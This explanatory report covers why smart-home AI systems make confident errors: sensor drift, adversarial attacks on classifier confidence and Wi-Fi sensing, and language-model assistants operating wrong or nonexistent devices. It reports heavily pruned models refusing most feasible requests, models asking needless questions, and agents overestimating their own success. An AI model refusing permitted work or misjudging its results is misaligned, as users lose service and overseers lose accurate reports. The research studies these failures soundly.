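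Some networks even become more confident as an input moves further away from anything in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019). ReLU is a very common step inside neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. It divides the possible inputs into regions, and inside each region every score follows a straight line. If x is an input and α a number that multiplies it, then for a large enough α the scores are

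zₖ(αx) = α × aₖ + bₖ

where aₖ and bₖ are constants for label k. The gap between two labels therefore grows in proportion to α unless their slopes are equal, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. Suppose there are two labels with slopes of 0.5 and 0.2 and no constants. The model's confidence is 57% when α is 1, 95% when α is 10 and 99.8% when α is 20. No evidence for the label has appeared in the meantime. The numbers have only become larger.

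The proof is less relevant to cameras, because pixel brightness has a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. It doesn't show whether a model's confidence will be high or low when a raccoon is at the door. It matters more for a faulty sensor whose readings go far outside their normal range, if nothing limits them before they reach the model.

One way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to keep the total amount of evidence, which softmax discards. In evidential deep learning, the network gives each label an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. With K labels, the formulas are

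S = Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1), pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S, u = K / S

where u is the uncertainty. With three labels and evidence of 57, 0 and 0, the top label gets a probability of 0.97 and the uncertainty is 0.05. If the evidence is only 0.6, 0 and 0, the same label comes first, but its probability is 0.44 and the uncertainty is 0.83.

*From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with softmax in Wi-Fi sensing. A person's movements change how radio waves travel between two Wi-Fi devices, and a classifier can learn which changes go with which activity. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings of one person in a laboratory, with 12 labels including "walk", "sit" and "empty room". Its median accuracy was 96.6% on held-out parts of the same recordings.

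They then used 11 sets of recordings in which the receiver's position, the person, the time of day or the room had changed. For each method, they flagged samples whose uncertainty was unusual for the label the model had chosen, with the limit set to reject about 5% of familiar samples. This flagged 22.5% of the samples from changed conditions with softmax and 82.5% with the evidential method. For one new receiver position, softmax did worse than chance because its uncertainty usually looked more normal on the changed samples than on the familiar ones.

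With one receiver in an office, the evidential method ranked a changed sample as more unusual than a familiar one in only 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It also can't identify what has changed, so an owner who got a warning wouldn't know whether a visitor or a moved router had caused it.

A model doesn't necessarily misclassify a changed sample, and Cotti and colleagues left accuracy after a change for future work. In *FuseFi* (2025), a system that recognised activities from Wi-Fi signals fell from 96.9% accuracy to 41.6% when its training data didn't include the people in the test. About four minutes of labelled recordings of a new person brought accuracy back to 94.7%. Neither study measured errors and confidence together, but their results suggest that a softmax-based Wi-Fi sensor could easily mislabel a new occupant with high confidence.

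### From simulation to the real world

Developers often train models on simulated scenes because real examples are expensive or dangerous to collect. Argüello Ron and colleagues tested how two models for search-and-rescue robots performed in the move from simulation to reality, using computer-generated pictures of a disaster arena and photographs of a physical version of it. One model classified small patches of terrain as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, a version of the widely used YOLO family, marked the parts of a picture that belonged to each category.

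| Model | Pictures | Accuracy | ECE | Share of picture labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | Simulated | 60.4% | 0.385 | – |
| Terrain classifier | Real | 58.1% | 0.403 | – |
| YOLO | Simulated | 54.0% | 0.448 | 6.0% |
| YOLO | Real | 98.5% | 0.035 | 1.0% |

The terrain classifier was already badly overconfident in simulation. Its average confidence, inferred from its figures, was about 99% in simulation and 98% on the photographs, although it was wrong about four times in ten. Its calibration error was higher on the photographs, but the increase is too small to count as a real effect once the analysis accounts for many patches coming from the same picture. The main cause of the overconfidence was probably the classifier's design, which divides probability among the labels and gives almost all of it to the highest-scoring one.

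YOLO labelled only 1% of each real picture on average, and the accuracy and calibration figures that seem to show an enormous improvement ignore the rest. A doorbell camera could get equally good figures by recognising a few well-lit visitors and labelling no one else.

A model can also rank cases well at a new site but give scores on the wrong scale, so a fixed threshold misclassifies many of them. Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, tested camera-based fall detection on nine collections of video. LLaVA, a general model for images and text with no special training on falls, scored a clip of a fall higher than a clip without one in 88% of pairs. But with a fixed threshold of 0.5, its balanced accuracy was only 68.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of falls and the share of other clips classified correctly, so guessing would give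 50%. Training on the eight other collections raised the two figures to 95% and 86.4%.

LLaVA's ranking was much better than its yes-or-no decisions because 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores. An owner who keeps the factory threshold could get too many alarms or too few, depending on whether the scores have shifted up or down. Ryu and Jung also found that detectors sometimes reported a new fall when the person had fallen earlier and was still on the floor.

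### Sensors that drift or fail

*Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) defines sensor drift as a change in a sensor's own properties that makes it respond differently in the same environment. *What changes after deployment?* (2026) lists ageing, temperature and mechanical stress as causes. Engineers correct drift by recalibrating the sensor, which means adjusting its readings to match the true values. Recalibrating a sensor is different from calibrating a model's confidence. A single recalibration doesn't last. In *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026), which includes a six-month series of measurements, long-term drift worsened performance by 24.6% to 57.2%.

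A simple occupancy detector shows how drift can produce a confident error. Suppose it measures how much a radio signal varies, calls the result x, and calculates the probability that somebody is in the room as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x − 5)))

In an empty room, x is 2 and p is 0.25%, so the model classifies the room as empty with very high confidence. If the sensor drifts upwards by 3, x becomes 5 and p becomes 50%, so a system with a high confidence threshold would abstain. If the drift reaches 6, p is 99.75%, and the model classifies the empty room as occupied with very high confidence. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning when the drift is 3, but the warning has disappeared by the time the drift reaches 6.

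*OpenCSI* (2026) reports a similar failure in a network of Wi-Fi sensors that detects whether a room is occupied. The system compares the current signal with a baseline recorded when the room is quiet. To imitate an outdated baseline, the researchers replaced one room's baseline with one from another room. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections into a figure between 0 and 1, fell from 0.98 to 0.25. The system recognised only 0.5% of the empty-room samples as empty, because the baselines differed so much that nearly every sample looked like movement.

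A separate check on the quality of the baseline detected the problem within seconds and could make the system reject its own answers. Thirty seconds of fresh measurements in a quiet room then restored the score to 0.98. However, swapping baselines causes a sudden, large change, and a slow drift may be harder to detect. A busy household may also not be quiet for thirty seconds when the system needs new measurements.

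Complete or partial sensor failures have similar effects. Guo and colleagues used a model to classify the activities of logistics workers who wore three motion sensors. On undamaged data from two people outside the training set, the model was wrong 23.2% of the time. The researchers then simulated a missing sensor, noise, lost data and delays. Across these conditions, 33.0% of the answers the system accepted were wrong. The share fell to 13.8% when a safety gate could request new data from a sensor or hand the case over. However, the gate received each sensor's data quality from the simulation, whereas a home system would have to estimate it.

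Physical changes do not always reduce a model's performance much. *LastAct* (2026) trained a model to recognise activities in several smart homes, then moved the recorded positions of sensors on the homes' floor plans. With the largest changes, the F1 score fell from 63.8 to 51.6 out of 100 in one home, but only from 68.9 to 68.2 in another. Like *OpenCSI*, the study measured whether the model's labels were correct but not how confident it was, so neither shows how many of the new errors would pass a given action threshold.

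### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also cause confident errors. Most research on such attacks looks at small input changes that make a model choose the wrong label. Obadinma and colleagues studied calibration attacks, which change the model's confidence but not its labels. The table shows how these attacks affected their ResNet on CIFAR-100. The model's accuracy stayed at 88.1% throughout.

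| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 |
| Raise confidence in every answer | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Lower confidence in every answer | 46.5% | 0.540 |
| Raise it for wrong answers, lower it for right ones | 50.2% | 0.606 |

A test of accuracy would show nothing unusual in any of these cases, but the consequences could be serious for a connected device that uses an action threshold. An attack that raises confidence could push a wrong "resident" label above the lock's threshold, and one that lowers confidence could keep a fall alarm silent even though the model had recognised the fall. Obadinma and colleagues found that common methods for detecting attacks were worse at detecting these than ordinary ones.

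Testing calibration as well as accuracy would catch most of these attacks, but not all. On Caltech-101, where the ResNet had been slightly underconfident, an attack that raised its confidence to 99.2% reduced the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028, which counts as better calibration. But a lock with a confidence threshold near 0.99 would probably accept many wrong answers it rejected before the attack. The experiments digitally altered images from standard collections, so they don't show how easily someone standing in front of a real door camera could achieve the same effect.

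### Attacks on Wi-Fi sensing

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested five types of model that use Wi-Fi signals to recognise what people are doing or who they are. The data came partly from a laboratory and partly from everyday settings with commercial devices. In the most severe tests, the attacker knew everything about the model. The study ran these attacks with and without physical limits, which kept the altered signal similar to one that could travel through a room. It also tested two defences. Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data, and randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input and uses the label that comes out most often.

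| Task and data | Attack success without physical limits | Attack success with limits | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, laboratory | 53.5% | 27.1% | 36.3% | 28.6% |
| Activity, everyday settings | 75.4% | 19.3% | 9.0% | 22.5% |
| Identity, laboratory | 8.2% | 7.0% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Identity, everyday settings | 2.2% | 5.4% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

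The physical limits made attacks on activity recognition much less successful, so tests without them probably exaggerate the danger to real homes. Attacks were also weaker when the attacker had to practise on a different model. These attacks succeeded in 14.4% of cases on activity in everyday settings without physical limits and in 5.0% with them. But neither defence made activity recognition dependable under a strong attack, which is worrying for fall detection, a form of activity recognition.

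The identity models look far safer, but the comparison isn't quite fair because any wrong label counted as a success against activity recognition, while an attack on identity had to produce a particular person's label. Larger models weren't safer. On the laboratory activity data, 4.2% of the attacks succeeded against the simplest network and 60.6% against the most modern one.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes altered the data inside the computer after the receiver had processed the radio signal, and didn't transmit anything through the air. They counted wrong labels but didn't report the confidence attached to them, so an action threshold might have stopped some of the successful attacks, or none.

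### False events that match the sensors

Some home systems check a device's reported state against other sensors. If a lamp reports that it is on, a light sensor in the room should show a brighter reading. These event verification systems aim to catch faked reports of events that never happened and suppressed reports of events that did. Either can lead to physical actions, because home automations often respond to reports from other devices. For example, a faked report that a light is on could unlock a patio door if the owner has linked the two.

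Ozmen, Song and colleagues showed in *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* (2023) that sensor evidence is often ambiguous. A television brightens a room as a lamp does, so its light can appear to confirm a false report that the lamp is on. An oven and an air conditioner can cancel out each other's effect on the temperature, so a temperature sensor detects neither. The readings in these cases are accurate. The mistake is treating a reading as proof of one event when it fits several, much as a softmax classifier returns the best match on its list as the answer.

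The researchers tested two verification systems, HAWatcher and Peeves, in a studio flat and a patient room with 12 actuators and 16 sensors in total. Of the patterns the systems used to recognise events, 71% were vulnerable to this kind of deception (75% of HAWatcher's and 67% of Peeves's). The researchers first changed the software to account for the joint effects of several devices, which stopped 64% of the attacks on HAWatcher and 40% of those on Peeves. They then stopped the rest by moving two sensors in each room so that every event left a distinct pattern.

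Moving a sensor gives the system better evidence, which recalibrating its confidence can't do. The defence succeeded completely, but it was tested in just two small spaces, on the assumption that the attacker can't tamper with the sensors. It also depends on the layout of the room, so a new television or rearranged furniture could make two events look alike again.

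## How language-model assistants choose the wrong device action

A language-model assistant can receive accurate sensor readings and still operate the wrong device. People rarely specify the device, action and setting they want, so the assistant has to infer whatever they leave out.

### From "it's stuffy in here" to a tool call

Suppose somebody in a bedroom says "it's stuffy in here". An assistant typically goes through these steps:

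1. It interprets the complaint. "Stuffy" might mean that the air is warm, humid or dusty.
2. It works out which room "here" refers to, for instance from the microphone that picked up the words.
3. It looks up the devices in that room and what they are doing now.
4. It picks a device, an operation and a value, and writes them as a tool call, such as "bedroom air purifier, fan speed, 80%".
5. It reads the reply from the device's software and tells the speaker what it has done.

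If the bedroom has no purifier, the assistant should say so, but it may start the one in the living room instead. If there are two purifiers, it may need to ask which one to use. If the only purifier is already running at full speed, another command won't help. A wrong guess in any of these cases can produce a command that looks like a correct one.

Simple software can catch some of these mistakes. *Trail* describes a home with four devices: a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony and a lock on the front door. In response to one request, the largest of three small Qwen2.5 models wrote a command to switch on a bedroom air conditioner, which the home didn't have. A program that compares each command with the list of installed devices can reject this one. But another request could have meant either light, and the program would accept a command for either one because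 both exist.

Speakers also indicate a device by pointing, or with phrases such as "that humming noise" or "my room". In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built 1,632 test cases around such requests, 272 of them recorded in real rooms. The 16 models tested did well when the speaker named the device, but substantially worse when they had to identify it from a gesture, a sound, a direction or the speaker's identity.

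### Requests the home can't fulfil

*HomeBench* (2025) tests whether a model can recognise an invalid instruction. Its simulated homes each have at least 47 devices of ten or more types. The instructions are valid, invalid or a mix of both. For example, if someone asks an assistant to dim the study lamp and start a study fan that doesn't exist, it should dim the lamp and explain that there is no fan.

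*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added time and physical effects. Its simulator models 17 types of device and calculates how they change a room's temperature, humidity, light and air quality. The benchmark has 600 requests of six kinds, with 50 possible and 50 impossible requests of each kind. The table shows the percentage that three models from 2025 handled correctly, excluding simple questions about the state of the home.

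| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command, possible | 84 | 76 | 86 |
| Explicit command, device missing | 88 | 72 | 92 |
| Vague complaint, possible to fix | 44 | 60 | 80 |
| Vague complaint, impossible to fix | 44 | 56 | 50 |
| Action at a set time, possible | 50 | 44 | 60 |
| Action at a set time, contradictory | 12 | 94 | 100 |
| Action tied to a machine finishing, possible | 46 | 60 | 72 |
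| Action tied to a machine finishing, contradictory | 34 | 76 | 92 |
| Two machines coordinated, possible | 34 | 46 | 56 |
| Two machines coordinated, impossible deadline | 32 | 50 | 44 |

In a typical contradictory request, the user says it's 6 p.m. when it isn't, and asks for the kitchen light to come on in five minutes, at 6:05. The assistant should point out the conflict before scheduling anything.

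Seo and colleagues divided GPT-4.1's failures on impossible requests into two main kinds. In "contradiction blindness", the model misses the problem and proceeds as if the request were valid. In "contradiction mishandling", it detects the problem but doesn't respond properly. Mishandling accounted for 23 of the 28 failures on vague complaints. In one case, the user wanted a warmer kitchen, but the kitchen had no heat pump, and the model ran the one in the living room.

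Blindness, or failing to notice the conflict, accounted for 95 of the 111 failures on schedules, even though the model's instructions told it to stop and report conflicting times. A missing device is easy to spot because it isn't on the list the model looks up. To find a conflict between times, the model has to check the clock or a machine's remaining running time and compare it with what the user said.

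GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it acts, caught every contradiction about a set time, but it properly answered only half of the complaints that the home couldn't fix. It took 109 seconds on average to handle a complaint that the home could fix, compared with 24 seconds for GPT-4.1.

Some of the failures in the table were harmless. GPT-4.1 often told lights to fade up or down over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked their brightness immediately. With a three-second delay before the check, the model's score on complaints that the home could fix rose from 44% to 62%.

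### When an assistant can correct itself

Error messages help assistants recover from mistakes. In more than 40% of the successful cases with explicit commands, the model first sent an invalid call and corrected it after reading the error. But when the model schedules commands for later, the simulator confirms only that it has stored the schedule. It doesn't check whether the commands will work, and it sends no error if they later fail. Seo and colleagues chose this design because real platforms can't check such commands in advance either.

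The researchers then tested whether a later check would help, using the 85 possible schedules that GPT-4.1 had got wrong. In one test, the simulator prompted the model every five minutes to review its schedule and the state of the home, and again after the schedule had run. The model fixed only 7 of the 85. In another test, the model received a message at the scheduled time that the device wasn't in the expected state, and it fixed 52.

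The model could often fix a mistake when told about it, but it rarely found one by itself. The failure message came from a checker that had the correct result in advance, and a real home wouldn't have such a checker. All 85 schedules could be carried out, so the tests don't show whether either check would detect a contradictory request.

### Acting when it should ask

Seo and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged it to use the tool when uncertain. Its score on vague complaints that the home could fix rose only from 44% to 50%. It had asked a question in just 10 of 28 failed cases, and the researchers think it often didn't recognise that the request was ambiguous.

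*SMH-Bench* (2026) tests this choice between acting and asking in some of its 1,100 tasks. Its simulated homes range from small flats to a house with 135 devices. Thirteen models attempted the tasks in two ways. In the interactive version, a model started with lists of rooms and devices, and could query the simulator, send commands and see the results. In the one-shot version, it received a full description of the home and had to respond without querying the simulator.

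The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed in the interactive version.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| Ambiguous request | 92.0 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| Automation | 64.0 | 68.7 | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| All tasks | 85.2 | 84.1 | 79.6 | 75.5 |

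Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the 13 models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The interactive version helped most with ambiguous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 91.3% of them when it could query the home, compared with 61.3% in the one-shot version. *SMH-Bench* suggests that without feedback, models tend to act on too little information. But the models in the one-shot version had a full description of the home, and their errors went in both directions:

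| Model, one-shot version | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 85 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly too ready to act. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked unnecessary questions far more often than they left out necessary ones. The benchmark counts an unnecessary question about a lamp and a missing question about a lock as one failure each, although the first is a nuisance and the second could leave the house unlocked.

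Automations were the hardest tasks for most models. To pass, a model had to set both the right trigger and the right actions. If a user wants the hall light to go off once the kitchen has had no movement for 15 minutes, a model that chooses the wrong sensor or delay creates a rule that can repeat the mistake every day. Other failures have no physical effect. In one case, a model that had to link lights to presence sensors inspected the sensors, asked the user to confirm which ones to use, and never created the rule.

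Larger homes also made mistakes more likely. In the interactive version, DeepSeek-V3.2 was given tasks involving several devices or conditions, and it completed 80.8% of them in the simplest homes and 14.0% in the house with 135 devices. In the larger house, a request such as "turn off the lights in every empty room" requires the model to check many rooms, and the task counts as failed if it misses a single light or switches off an extra one.

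In nearly half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's classified errors in the interactive version, a tool call omitted a required value or left it empty. One model, for example, tried to start the correct water heater but left out the temperature and the amount of water. The simulator rejects such calls and leaves the home unchanged, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant often operates the wrong device. A valid command to the wrong device is much worse for physical safety, because the software can't catch the error by checking the command's format.

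### Noticing that something is wrong

An assistant may also monitor the home and act without a request. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise an abnormal situation, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time or an unlocked door when everyone is out. Half of the 4,400 samples are normal. Some samples show the state of 62 devices at a single moment. Others are sequences of events in which the problem becomes visible only over time, such as humidity that keeps falling while a humidifier is running.

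| Model | Snapshots: problems found | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: problems found | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

The false alarm columns give the share of normal samples that the model called abnormal. Gemini 2.5 Pro found most of the problems in the sequences, but mainly because it called most sequences abnormal. GPT-5 missed about half of the problems and raised far fewer false alarms. Its figures imply that it classified 63% of the sequences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and that this was the best result among the ten models in the main comparison.

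The models were even worse at identifying which devices were responsible. To score this, Zou and colleagues divided the number of devices the model named correctly by the total number of different devices named by the model or the answer key. For example, if a heater and an air conditioner are in conflict and the model names the heater and a lamp, it has one device right out of three and scores 0.33. The best average score was 0.491 for snapshots and 0.365 for sequences. An assistant could therefore correctly detect a problem and still switch off the wrong device.

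### Smaller models for household devices

Developers can make a model cheaper to run by pruning it, which means removing some of its internal parts. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's Alexa division studied how pruning affects device control. They pruned four Qwen models, retrained them on smart-home requests and tested them on more than 19,500 examples from two public collections, including *HomeBench*, and Amazon's own data.

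Researchers divided each command into four parts. In "dim the bedroom light to 50", the operation is "set", the device is the bedroom light, the property is brightness and the value is 50. Removing 10% of a model usually did little harm. In the three models without specialised sub-networks, removing 50% reduced accuracy by 24.2 percentage points on the device, 21.1 on the operation, 20.7 on the value and 14.5 on the property.

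The operation and the property come from a short list that hardly changes between requests, but the device and the value depend on the home and the request. A heavily pruned model may therefore still produce a command to set brightness when it should, but choose the wrong lamp or level.

Heavy pruning also made models refuse requests that they could have carried out. Before pruning, Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of such requests in *HomeBench*. After the researchers removed half of the model, it refused 56.2% with one pruning method and 80.8% with another. The second version also refused 99.9% of the impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that used only those. About 40% of the requests in the *HomeBench* test set are entirely impossible, so an assistant that never did anything would score about 40%.

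The fourth model was much less sensitive to pruning. It contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of its experts, which reduced its size by almost two thirds but hardly changed its accuracy. All four models belong to the same family, so pruning may affect other models differently.

### Confidence in a whole task

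The home benchmarks record whether an assistant acted correctly but not how confident it was. Some research on other kinds of agent does measure confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

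| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were even higher before any work had begun, averaging 99%. Seeing the finished solution didn't make the reviewers much better at recognising failures, and may have made them worse. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a task it would solve above one it would fail in 64% of pairs when it judged only the task, and in 55% when it saw the solution, where guessing would give 50%. With only 100 tasks, the difference between 64% and 55% could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty.

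These gaps don't apply directly to homes. The programming tasks required changes to about four files on average, and most attempts failed. Household requests are much shorter, and the best model in *SMH-Bench* completed 85.2% of them. A reviewer that estimated a 77% chance of success for each request would have been slightly underconfident.

Difficulty telling success from failure may matter more for homes. Gemini 3 Pro's reviewer ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one in only 51% of pairs, which is close to chance. If an assistant judged its own device commands that badly, no confidence threshold for acting could separate good commands from bad ones. This seems most likely with automations, because they take several steps and their results appear only later.

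Confidence can also depend on which tools an agent uses. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared web search with running code, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They measured the model's average confidence in its wrong answers to questions it got wrong both with and without a tool. Its confidence rose from 0.879 to 0.948 on one set of factual questions when it was trained to search the web, but fell from 0.971 to 0.890 on a set of mathematics problems when it was trained to run code.

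Web search raised the model's accuracy on the factual questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, but also made it more confident in its remaining errors. Search results can seem to support a wrong answer, whereas a program that fails or returns an unexpected number gives the model evidence that its answer may be wrong.

In a home, a camera description resembles a search result, because it may be wrong and the assistant can't easily check it. An error message from a thermostat resembles the output of a program. But a message that a command succeeded can be misleading. If an assistant turns on the wrong heater, the heater correctly reports that it is on, and the assistant may conclude that it did what the user wanted. Xuan and colleagues didn't test household devices, so it's plausible, but not established, that their result extends to them.

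A mistake early in a task can also be hard to detect by the end. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) point out in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that an agent may choose the wrong tool while uncertain, continue without difficulty and finish with high confidence in a wrong result. If an assistant is unsure which of two bedrooms to heat, picks one and then sets the heater there successfully, the last step alone doesn't show the earlier doubt.

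The researchers estimated confidence from the word probabilities at every step. On a set of very hard exam questions, this method had an expected calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.656 when the agents stated their own confidence. But it gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones in only 64.4% of pairs, up from 61.4%. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lowering confidence in general, which would make an assistant more cautious but not much better at choosing when to act.

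### Why scoring can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common ways of scoring language models encourage guessing. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to favour models that guess.

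They propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. The trade-off is then the same as for the lock's threshold. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, announcing penalties of up to 100 points barely changed how often existing models skipped a question. Kalai and colleagues' argument is about what models learn when developers optimise them for a particular score, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the result suggests that adding a sentence about the danger of wrong actions to an assistant's instructions can't replace such training.

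The home benchmarks avoid part of the problem because they give credit for refusing an impossible request or asking a necessary question. But they usually count all failures equally. A model that maximised its *SMH-Bench* score would operate any device, including the front door, whenever acting was more likely than asking to be the expected response, which amounts to a 50% threshold.

### Wrong descriptions from home cameras

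When an assistant relies on a camera, it can choose the wrong action because the description of the scene is wrong. In October 2025, Ars Technica published an account of living with Gemini for Home whose headline quoted one of the assistant's summaries, "Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room". There was no deer, and the summary is a confident error because "unexpectedly" describes the event as surprising without suggesting that the camera might have misidentified the animal.

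One such report doesn't show how often these mistakes happen. Google has since added pets' names and sounds to camera descriptions, which may prevent some of them. But with Google's newer camera automations, a mistake that once produced only a strange summary can now switch on a device.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, suggests that such errors aren't limited to one product. It contains 2,876 short questions about images, based on tasks people find easy, such as reading text, counting and tracking objects. The models tested showed consistent weaknesses.

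Even rare mistakes matter for a home camera, because it records the same driveway many times a day in changing light. A model may recognise an empty driveway in almost every clip, but if it wrongly reports a "red BMW" once, that is enough to start the automation.

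## How errors spread through a home and its digital twin

If a home's software wrongly records that a red BMW is in the driveway, that error can trigger every rule that mentions the car. Constantinescu (2025), in *Legal landmines of real-time sensor twins*, notes that many households already have a simple digital twin under another name, such as a security app that shows which doors are open or a dashboard that shows which rooms are occupied. These twins help determine when doors lock, appliances turn off and alarms sound.

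Errors can reinforce themselves. A model reaches a wrong conclusion, and the digital twin stores it as a fact, often without recording how confident the model was. Other rules act on it and change the house, so the next sensor readings partly reflect the original mistake and can seem to confirm it.

### How "nobody home" sets off an alarm

Suppose a household sets its system to lock the front door, arm the alarm and turn down the heating when nobody is home. One evening a resident goes to bed early, and the house becomes still.

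Many home motion sensors are passive infrared sensors, which respond to warm bodies that move. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) quotes a detection rate of only 33% for people who are present and a false detection rate of 3%. Sleepers are especially easy to miss. *Identifying Human Indoor Daily Life Behavior employing Thermal Sensor Arrays (TSAs)* (2024) describes an earlier system that combined a passive infrared sensor with a heat-sensing array but could still lose track of someone who had not moved for a long time.

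A model can turn this weak evidence into high confidence. Suppose somebody is home on 95% of nights and the model receives a reading every few minutes. If it treats the readings as independent, the probability that the house is empty after n readings without motion is

P(empty) = 0.05 × 0.97ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.97ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.67ⁿ)

That gives 7% after one reading, 68% after ten and 98.9% after twenty. But the readings aren't independent. A sensor that misses a sleeper once will probably miss the same sleeper the next nineteen times, so twenty quiet readings provide little more evidence than one. The 2019 study dealt with missed detections by assuming that people had stayed home during short gaps, but even the longest gap it tested, two hours, is shorter than a night's sleep.

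Cameras can detect a person who isn't moving, but they can still lead a system to report an occupied room as empty. Qaisar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Study on Surveillance Video-Based Indoor Occupancy Measurement for Occupant-Centric Control*, counted people in footage from a research laboratory in Beijing. In the simplest version, the software discards every detection below a fixed confidence threshold and counts the rest. If the only person in the room is half hidden and the confidence of the detection falls just below the threshold, the count is zero. Such a threshold normally makes a system more cautious, but here it makes the system report an empty room with no indication that someone might be there.

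The best version used a language model to correct doubtful counts. It was 88.2% accurate and gave fewer false reports of an empty room. In a simulated building, a heating and cooling controller using its counts could save 17.9% of the energy. This explains why owners want such systems despite the mistakes.

In the sleeping household, the rest of the chain might go like this:

1. The model returns "nobody home, 98.9%", and the twin records the house as empty.
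2. Three rules read the record. The front door locks, the alarm arms and the heating turns down. Each device correctly reports that it has carried out its command.
3. The bedroom cools. *Artificial intelligence-driven digital twin of a modern house demonstrated in virtual reality* (2022) shows how a twin can infer from temperature that somebody is in a room: a sensor under an office desk picked up the occupant's body heat between 11:00 and 14:00. If the sleeping household's twin uses temperature in this way, the cooling bedroom looks like further evidence that nobody is there, although the twin's own command caused the cooling.
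4. At 3 a.m. the resident gets up for a glass of water, and the sensor on the landing detects motion. The house is on record as empty and the alarm is armed, so the siren sounds.

The motion at 3 a.m. was the best evidence all night that the record was wrong and somebody was home. If the rule "motion means somebody is home" had run first, it would have corrected the record and disarmed the alarm. The alarm rule ran first, so the system treated the motion as an intruder. Even before then, no outside door had opened since the resident last moved, so nobody could have left, but the occupancy model used only motion readings.

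### Rules that set each other off

The opposite mistake, treating an empty home as occupied, can happen without any faulty reading. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes an apartment with three sensible rules. A robot vacuum cleans on a schedule, motion in the entrance hall sets a flag indicating that somebody is present, and the front door unlocks if the flag is set during the day. When the vacuum crosses the hall during the day while everyone is out, the door unlocks. The motion sensor correctly detected movement, but a rule treated that movement as a person's presence, and the lock received the flag with no record of what had caused it.

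The researchers collected 203 rules from public repositories and the documentation of two home platforms, and placed them in 70 simulated apartments. In 39 of the apartments, at least one rule conflicted with another, and 88 of the rules (43%) were involved. They sorted these rules by the kind of conflict:

- 38 directly contradicted another rule, for instance by switching on an air conditioner that the other rule switched off.
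- 31 conflicted through a shared physical condition. A heater might warm a room until a motorised window opens, which cools the room and restarts the heater.
- 19 conflicted through a chain of devices. An energy-saving rule might switch off a plug at night without any mention of the security camera that draws its power from it.

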